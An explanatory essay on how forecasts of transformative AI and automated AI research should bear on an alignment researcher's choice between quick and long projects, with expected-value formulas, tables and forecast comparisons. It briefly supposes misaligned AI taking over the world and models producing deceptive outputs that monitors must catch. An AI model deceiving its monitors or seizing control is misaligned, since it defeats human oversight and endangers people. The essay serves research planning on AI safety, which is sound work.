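# How AI timelines should affect an alignment researcher's choice of projects

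## What AI timelines are and how they have moved since 2022

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Many people in the field expect transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, and think their work has to take effect before it arrives. Nobody knows when that will be. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to each possible arrival date of a specified AI milestone. Those probabilities affect which projects are worth starting.

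A researcher at the end of 2026 might be choosing between two projects. One would take a year and test whether a monitoring tool catches deceptive outputs from current models. The other would take six years and develop a theory of what it means for a trained system to have a goal. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, companies will have about two years to use the monitoring result, but the theory will be less than half finished. If it arrives in 2046, other people will have had more than a decade to build on the theory, but the models in the monitoring study will have gone out of use long before. The better project may therefore depend on when transformative AI arrives, even if the researcher's skills and interests stay the same.

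The monitoring project is near-term research, which AI companies could use on current or next-generation systems within a few years. The theory is foundational research, which aims at basic understanding and which people expect to be of practical use only after many years or further discoveries. For both, the length of the project matters less than its time to payoff, which runs from the start of the work to its first effect and includes the time others need to adopt the result. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have real impact because the author has to plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for readers to act on it.

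### A distribution rather than a date

People usually state their timelines as a single year, most often the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Ord's essay shows how much uncertainty this leaves out, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people with short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He thought 2028 was the single most likely year, but put only a 27% chance on the milestone arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (the 10th to 90th percentiles) ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

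Ord also cuts the same forecast up by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The six-year theory project, if it starts at the turn of 2027, ends in January 2033, just as the next term does. Someone who knew only the median would write the project off, since 2030 comes first. On the whole distribution it has a 37% chance of being finished before the milestone. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so the 37% is stale.)

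The long right-hand tail also leads people to argue when they do not disagree. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements are true on his distribution.

### Which milestone, and what happens after it

An AI timeline forecast means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning because projects that produce results after it is reached are likely to be seriously disrupted.

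Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less clearly defined. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify, whereas the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel requires AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does, and his median estimate for that is 2032. Companies also use their own terms, such as "powerful AI" in Anthropic's prediction for early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt had to work out what would count as that prediction coming true before he could explain why he doubted it.

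Full automation of AI R&D is narrower: the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development without people. The most closely watched forecasts of the approach to it come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which uses three milestones:

- Automated Coder, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
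- Superhuman AI Researcher, in the definition that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

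The Superhuman AI Researcher falls a little short of full automation as defined above, because a company could prefer the AI-only staff to the human-only staff and still benefit from employing people as well.

None of these is the same as the moment when research stops being useful. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by "timelines": the time until AI affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events (the point of no return), and until AIs are visibly in charge. An alignment researcher probably cares most about the point of no return. It is also the hardest to define, and hardly anyone forecasts it directly.

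Takeoff speed is a separate quantity. Timelines concern when a milestone arrives; takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow once it has. The two can come apart within one person's views. Greenblatt, commenting on LessWrong under the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), placed himself close to Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project overall, but with a somewhat earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He expects coding to fall sooner and everything else to take longer. (He added that his views are not very stable on reflection.)

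In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, showed how wide the uncertainty about takeoff is. The group's model leaves out faster chip research and production, so in each simulated future he capped the time between the two milestones at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal odds. He also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of cases, because the model might have missed some bottlenecks. A six-month takeoff would leave a researcher almost no time to work alongside automated coders before AI outclasses people at everything, while a ten-year takeoff could be long enough to produce most of a career's research.

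### The record since 2022

Since 2022, forecasts have mostly moved earlier, though the trend was interrupted in 2025. Ord reproduces a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Specialists' forecasts also moved earlier, but by less. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers who had presented at the top AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord, the expected wait shortened by about 30% between the two surveys.

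The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant ten to twenty years and "long" meant no sign of AGI in the next thirty. Ten to twenty years now counts as long. Ord's example of someone with this view is Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the short end. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

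The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Ord reports that by the main stage of writing, Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved later and 2027 had become an illustrative early case. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

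The August 2026 update is worth going through, because it shows what such a forecast consists of. Its simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time left until the Automated Coder is then

*time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]*

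Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the guesses. It moves to late 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, which is what the group calculates if the bias in Anthropic's staff surveys has stayed constant. It moves to spring 2030 if today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The surveys are also weak evidence, because the earlier one gives a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one gives a geometric mean.

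Since that update in August, all of the group's forecasts have explicitly assumed that nobody slows AI down. Some members had already been assuming this without saying so clearly. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may impose a slowdown should therefore expect somewhat later dates than the group forecasts.

In November 2026 the group's dates jumped. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relays the main finding that Anthropic's capabilities, measured on an internal index that combines many tests, had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. AI itself was probably the main reason the pace was still high. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the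 unredacted text. Lifland and colleagues take the finding to imply that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

The table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
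| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median mid 2028 |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| 2026 | Ord, Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| August 2026 | Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, if nobody slows progress |
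| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |

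Rows are directly comparable only if they have the same milestone and the same condition. This is true of Lifland's shift in November, when his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

### What forecasters still disagree about

People disagree about how far the November evidence should shift anyone's timelines, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues note that the assessors would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said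 that many of the conclusions matched his own but that the size of the effect was hard to pin down. The doubling also concerns well-specified tasks, where one would expect AI to improve first.

Cotra nonetheless thinks the finding is the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She reasons from how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to double the pace of overall AI progress. Better algorithms are only one input to capabilities, alongside computing power for training, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report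 about twelve. If the acceleration leads to further acceleration, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

If AI is not making researchers anything like ten times as productive, it probably did not cause the doubling, and forecasts that assume it did lose much of their support. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence against such a large productivity gain. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work show it completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. But Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. They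 have yet to settle whether fast gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the messier parts of research.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. When they restrict their full model to futures that match the 1.7 figure, it gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction and overdue, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

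Ord argues that, given this kind of disagreement, nobody should hold a narrow forecast. Someone confident of a three-year window must believe that equally informed people who expect a different date have almost no chance of judging the question better, when peers should do so about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge their evidence and rules of thumb. Most of them hold broad distributions too. In Epoch AI's summary of the leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

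The argument is a good reason to avoid false precision, but it is less help in deciding how much probability to put on the next few years, which the researcher with the six-year project most needs to know. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Lifland and colleagues give Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a different but comparably drastic milestone, a 35–65% chance of arriving within about fourteen months if nobody slows down. Both forecasts are compatible with broad distributions with long tails. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach, but the result depends on how they are weighted, which he leaves to the reader.

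## The chance that a project pays off in time

A researcher who has settled on a probability distribution, however roughly, can use it to compare projects. For each date on which AI might arrive, they also need an estimate of what the project would be worth if it arrived then. ("AI arrives" means that it reaches whichever milestone the researcher treats as the deadline.) The project's expected value is the sum of those values, each multiplied by the probability of its date:

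*expected value = Σ P(AI arrives at date t) × (value of the project if AI arrives at date t)*

This example compares the one-year monitoring study with the six-year theory of goals, both starting in January 2027, and assumes that AI can arrive in only three years. The table uses imaginary values on an arbitrary scale.

| AI arrives in | Value of the monitoring study | Value of the theory |
|---|---|---|
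| 2029 | 10 | 0 |
| 2036 | 4 | 8 |
| 2046 | 1 | 20 |

Someone who gives these dates probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% gets an expected value of 4.6 for the monitoring study and 10.4 for the theory. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the monitoring study has the higher expected value, at 7.9 against 3.6. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* also separates the probability of each timeline from a strategy's leverage, meaning its expected impact if that timeline is correct. Work may have more leverage if AI comes soon, but that is a separate question from whether it will be finished in time.

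A LessWrong post, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, turns the calculation into an exercise for people entering the field. For each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, they write down their credence that AGI will arrive then, the plan they would follow if they were certain of it, and how much that plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's impact by their credence in its date and follow the plan with the highest product. One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, complained that the dates would mislead people like him, and the author replied that anyone could choose other years.

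A bigger problem is that the exercise uses only one term of the sum for each plan. It counts the value of the 2027 plan only if AGI arrives in 2027, but work finished by then might still be useful if AGI arrives in 2032 or 2042. The exercise therefore undervalues quick projects, unless their results go out of date almost immediately.

### A constant yearly chance of arrival

Estimating a separate value for every date is mostly guesswork. A common shortcut is to assume that a project has its full value if it pays off before AI arrives and no value otherwise. The sum then reduces to

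*expected value = value if finished × P(AI arrives after the time to payoff)*

Suppose that AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median arrival date is *m* years away, the chance that AI has not arrived is a half after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m* years, and so on. A project that takes *L* years to pay off therefore finishes in time with probability 2^(−L/m). Dividing the one-year project's chance by the five-year project's gives the break-even multiple, 2^(4/m), which is how many times more valuable the slow project must be, if finished in time, to match the fast one in expectation. The figures below are an illustration, not anyone's forecast.

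| Median time until AI arrives | One-year project finishes in time | Five-year project finishes in time | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 79% | 31% | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 87% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 93% | 71% | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 97% | 84% | 1.15 |

The table assumes that both projects take as long as planned, including the time others need to adopt the results. It also assumes that a project finished a week before AI arrives is worth as much as one finished a decade before. The value of a project already includes the chance that the research works. If a theory has a one in ten chance of working, its success has to be worth ten times as much to make up for that, and the break-even multiple applies on top.

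The multiple rises quickly when the median is very close. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a range for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The middle of that range puts the median about fourteen months away, which would make the multiple about 11.

Comparing one long project with one short project also makes the long one look better than it is, because someone who finishes the short one can start another. It is fairer to compare a five-year project with five one-year projects in a row. With no deadline, the five-year project would have to be worth five times as much as a one-year project to match them. With a three-year median it has to be worth 8.4 times as much, and with a ten-year median 5.8 times. Timelines matter less in this comparison, because the later one-year projects might not finish in time either. The three-year median raises the value the long project needs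 by a factor of 1.7, from 5 to 8.4, compared with the factor of 2.5 in the table.

A constant yearly chance fits the long tails of real forecasts badly. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses in *Broad Timelines*, the median was four years away, and 24% of the probability fell after January 2037. A constant yearly chance with the same median puts only about 15% there, so the formula understates the chance that very long projects pay off in time when the median is short. The formula is closer to Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038. With that median, it gives a 25% chance of transformative AI within five years, while Ord gives about 20%.

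### A book and a doctorate

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord does this calculation for his own work. He was not sure he should write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There was time, and people who work on the biggest risks now tell him the book inspired them to do so. Afterwards he thought it was too late to write another, but he has since decided he gave this argument too much weight. He thinks a book needs five years to have an impact and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

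The success of *The Precipice* is weak evidence that writing it was the right decision, since everyone who bet that AI would not arrive by now was right. The case for another book rests on the 80% figure, which depends on Ord's distribution for when AI will arrive. Under the Kokotajlo forecast he discusses, which has a median of 2030, a book begun in March 2026 would keep less than half its value.

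As a rule of thumb, Ord also guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after they allowed for timelines. His reason is that people's best options are often several times better than their second best. If the deadline were all that mattered, half would be too low. His median for transformative AI is about twelve years away, so even a ten-year project has a better than even chance of finishing in time. To be the better choice, it needs to be at most about twice as valuable as a quick project, and an option several times as valuable would easily qualify. Much of the reduction to half must therefore come from his other consideration, that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

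According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the risk of AI arriving first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth, or even half. A project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that. How far this applies to alignment researchers depends on how often they have such a project available.

Ord's examples in *Broad Timelines* are mostly things that grow by attracting other people. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people give more to those in the poorest countries, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A theory of goals might also found a field, but most research projects do not, so the length of a project is no reason to assume it has a tenfold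 advantage.

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, had worked through a less favourable case in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI was July 2027. They gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9% raises the 41% to 45% (41/91), so a six-year delay would preserve 45% of the value of someone's career. The delay would be worth taking if it slightly more than doubled their impact.

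Lawsen did not think anyone should take those estimates at face value. He argued that the distribution should be flatter because such forecasts are so unreliable, and that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than timelines. A commenter agreed about fit but replied that shorter timelines should still require a better fit. Both points can be right, because a requirement to double one's impact would rule out a PhD that is slightly better than the alternative but not one that is five times better.

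Lawsen also pointed out that if AGI arrives soon, it will probably be because something like current methods scaled up to it, and that academics have a harder time working on the most advanced models than people in industry do. A PhD might therefore be less useful if timelines are short, even if the student finishes in time. The simple formula overstates the case for the PhD because it multiplies one probability by one fixed value, when the value of finishing also depends on when AGI arrives.

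### Partial results, delays and late work

A PhD is also a poor example of a project that pays off only at the end. Lawsen compared it to an entry-level research job, and mentioned a paper by Collin Burns, who was only in his second year at the time. If a fraction *f* of a project's value becomes available after *s* years and the rest after *L* years, then

*expected value = full value × [f × P(AI arrives after s) + (1 − f) × P(AI arrives after L)]*

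Suppose the median AI timeline is three years. A five-year project that delivers all its value at the end must be worth 2.5 times as much as a one-year project to break even. If it delivers 30% of its value after two years, it only needs to be worth 1.9 times as much.

Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to companies in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Since very capable AI could plausibly arrive before 2030, its developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if it does. (In computer science, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it.) An individual researcher can do something similar by working first on the parts that would be useful by themselves. This is easier for some projects than for others. Half of a set of tests for deceptive behaviour is still a set of tests, but a theory of goals may be no use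 until its central definition works. (AI systems might also be able to finish what the researcher leaves behind, which would make an unfinished theory worth more.)

Adoption delays reduce the value of both projects but do not necessarily change which one is better. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the break-even multiple depends only on the difference between the two times to payoff. If the median is three years and companies take an extra year to adopt either result, the one-year project's chance of paying off in time falls from 79% to 63% and the five-year project's from 31% to 25%, but the multiple is still 2.5. The multiple changes only if the delays differ. If companies adopt the monitoring result in six months, but other researchers need two years to turn the five-year project's theory into a usable method, the gap grows from four years to five and a half and the multiple rises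 to 3.6.

Near-term research can also take a long time to be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investment in evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research, but warns that many of its proposed preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. Some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A monitoring study that depends on a new industry standard to have any effect could therefore come too late, even if the experiments take only a year.

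Overruns hurt long projects more if they are proportional to the planned length. If everything takes 50% longer than expected, the one-year project takes eighteen months and the five-year project takes seven and a half years. The break-even multiple then rises from 2.5 to 4 with a three-year median, and from 1.3 to 1.5 with a ten-year median. A researcher's habit of underestimating how long projects take matters more here than uncertainty in their estimates. With a three-year median, a project that is equally likely to take three years or seven has a 35% chance of finishing in time, slightly better than one that takes exactly five.

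Work that misses the deadline may still have some value. Lawsen thought it very unlikely that work would be useless once Metaculus declared that AGI had arrived. If late projects keep a quarter of their value, the multiple for a median timeline of three years falls from 2.5 to 1.7.

How much value a late project keeps depends on how quickly AI systems can do without human help. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that a superintelligent system might need from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to become competent at senior jobs such as running Apple or being a partner in a law firm, because it would lack practical experience and people's trust. Alignment research may be closer to the short end, since much of the relevant experience comes from experiments on AI models, which AI systems could run themselves.

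The real deadline could also come before the milestone, if companies make irreversible decisions while they are still building the system. Moving the deadline a year earlier has the same effect as adding a year to every project's adoption delay. If the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, every project loses the same share of its expected value, so the choice between them does not change.

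## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives soon

Someone who gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years might reasonably spend more than a fifth of their effort preparing for that case. If AI comes that soon, few people will have had the chance to make it safe, so each person's work could matter more. That would give quick projects an advantage in addition to their better chance of finishing in time.

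### A model of early and late arrival

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turned this argument into an explicit model. It assumes that nobody knows when AI will arrive, that extra work on safety has diminishing returns, and that more people will work on it in future. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, whereas a later arrival would give many others time to help.

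Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, compared two problems. In the "soon" problem (S), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the "later" problem (L), it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value *v* of a little extra work on either one is the probability *p* of facing that problem, multiplied by the probability *m* that the extra work solves it:

*v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [m(S) ÷ m(L)]*

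The hard part is *m*, because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, every doubling of effort has the same chance of being the one that succeeds. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller effort. In general, its value is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt also multiplies by *n*, which measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The comparison becomes

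*v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]*

His colleagues' median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if AI came later. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work aimed at AI coming soon was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at it coming later, even though the soon case was less likely.

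This assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that past work drives future work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who raises the total by 1% now then leaves it 1% higher at every later date, and with these diminishing returns a 1% rise is worth the same whenever AI arrives. What matters is how hard it is to add 1%, which depends on *h*, the amount of work people have already done:

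*v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]*

The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later problem would then be worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He tentatively concluded that people should focus more on early arrival, and that the difference in value was too small to justify ignoring either problem.

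For an individual researcher, the choice between these models depends on whether a project will draw other people in. A theory of goals is closer to the exponential model if it starts a new line of research, and closer to the other model if nobody takes it up. Cotton-Barratt thought work on the later problem was useful mainly because it attracted attention and more work.

The estimates varied widely. Guesses at how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. With the other two inputs at their medians, that range alone moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to 9.9. The answer also depends on the rate of diminishing returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the value of an extra year fell with the square root of the total work, the tenfold difference in work would multiply the answer by only 3.2, making it almost exactly 1. With no diminishing returns,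 the answer would be 0.33, which strongly favors the later problem.

Using a single figure for the total also creates a subtler problem because, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, the model needs the average of 1/*r*. If the later problem is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 9,000 researcher-years, an extra year is worth as much as it would be if the total were known to be 1,800, far below the average of 5,000. The amount of work people will do is probably harder to predict over several decades than over a few years, so using the average of 1/*r* raises the value of work on late arrival.

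In 2015, "soon" meant before 2035, which many people would now call a medium timeline. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the model's structure. With a cut-off of five years, Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within that time makes early arrival 0.25 times as likely as later arrival, close to the original 0.22. The inputs for relevance and total work would need new estimates.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

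In March 2026 Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's argument for broad timelines. He agreed with much of it, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because he considered them likely. He put the chance of full automation of AI R&D at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account made his distribution a bit wider and his median a bit later, but it also raised his probability of very short timelines, so he doubted it affected the conclusion much.

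Besides neglectedness, Greenblatt's case was about leverage. He argued that it is easier to aim work at a world that has not changed much. Trevor Levin summarises Greenblatt's reasons and gives some examples in *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving. If AI comes soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, roughly which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge. A researcher studying how to monitor current models would then be studying something close to the systems that matter. AI that comes in 2046 could be very different. Greenblatt also expected people to think more clearly about a problem that feels close and concrete.

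He also thought that short timelines were riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more when the risk is higher, though he said this depended on his views about how large the risk is. Oscar Delaney explains why in *What timelines to act on*. If the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, so those are the ones to focus on. If the risk is very high, people may have little hope unless AI takes longer to arrive, so it may be better to prepare for longer timelines.

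A logistic curve, which Delaney mentions, captures both views. On this curve, the effect of a small push is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, so it is largest when the two are about equally likely. Suppose two people both think catastrophe is more likely if AI comes early. The first puts the risk at 30% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. The products are 0.21 and 0.09, so a push does 2.3 times as much good if AI comes early. The second puts the risks at 95% and 60%. The products are about 0.05 and 0.24, so the same push does five times as much good if AI comes late. This gives the first person, but not the second, a reason to focus on early arrival.

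Greenblatt's last argument was about how much of a project's value survives if AI arrives at a different time or in a different form than the project assumed. He expected work aimed at short timelines to hold up fairly well if AI took longer, and usually to do little harm. He thought work aimed at long timelines would hold up less well if AI came early.

Delaney also argues that a researcher who prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong has time to do something else, while one who prepares for late arrival may not. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years no matter how many people join at the end. Theoretical work also takes time that extra people can't replace if each discovery depends on the one before. Researchers who wait to see whether timelines are long could lose the years in which someone would have made the first few discoveries.

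Delaney also lists reasons to focus on later arrival. Many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Governments may also become more receptive to regulation. He thinks the reasons for focusing on short timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests acting as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's distribution. That is early 2029 for full automation of AI R&D, interpolating between Greenblatt's figures, and around 2033 for transformative AI, according to Ord.

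Delaney calls this very simplistic. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at the leading AI companies focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree about when AI will arrive.

### When the important decisions happen

Levin turns Greenblatt's arguments into a calculation. He starts by replacing the date of a capability milestone with a distribution of "decision importance", the share of people's influence over the outcome that falls in each period. AI companies and governments have probably already made some of the important decisions, and they will make others after AI can do research on its own. Greenblatt's distribution of decision importance is therefore later than his timelines. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by September 2028, but when he talked with Levin, he endorsed putting only about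 15% of decision importance before 2029.

Levin then multiplies each period's share by the leverage a person would have in it. He gives the years before 2029 three times the leverage of 2029–2036, and the years after 2036 a third of it. The 15% before 2029 becomes 45, and the other periods come to 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each number by the total of 103.3 turns them back into shares. The last column below repeats the calculation with milder multipliers, chosen here to test the result.

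| Period | Share of decision importance | Weighted by 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Weighted by 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

With Levin's multipliers, the period before 2029 goes from the least important to by far the most important. With the milder ones, the four periods are almost equal, though the years after 2036 still count for slightly more than the others.

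He applies this to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that. If they achieve nothing while studying, and all the importance before 2029 falls in those two years, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. If work before 2029 counts three times as much, starting immediately scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, so the advice reverses.

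The advice on the degree is less sensitive to the exact multiplier than the table suggests. It reverses at any multiplier above 1.2, including the milder 1.5 (67.5 against 63). The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect then. To be worth taking, the degree would have to make the person 33% more effective if the early years have no extra leverage, 50% more effective with a multiplier of 1.5, and twice as effective with a multiplier of 3.

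The choice between research projects can change more easily. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% for 2029, 2036 and 2046, the theory beat the monitoring study by 10.4 to 4.6. With the same projects and timelines, but multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 for those dates, the monitoring study wins by 10.3 to 5.1. With multipliers of 1.5, 1 and 2/3, the theory wins again, by 7.7 to 6.0.

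Anyone applying a multiplier for leverage should check that their values do not already include it. If the 10 for the monitoring study measures how good the research is, a multiplier can convert that into an effect on the outcome. But if the 10 already measures how much the study would reduce the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives in 2029, the multiplier would count leverage twice.

The multipliers are weakly supported, and Levin says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. His multipliers give the years before 2029 nine times the leverage of those after 2036. Cotton-Barratt's median estimates imply a ratio of 15 between his two periods in the first model, and 3 in the second.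 The periods are different, so this is only a rough check, but nine is at least within the range that people have defended.

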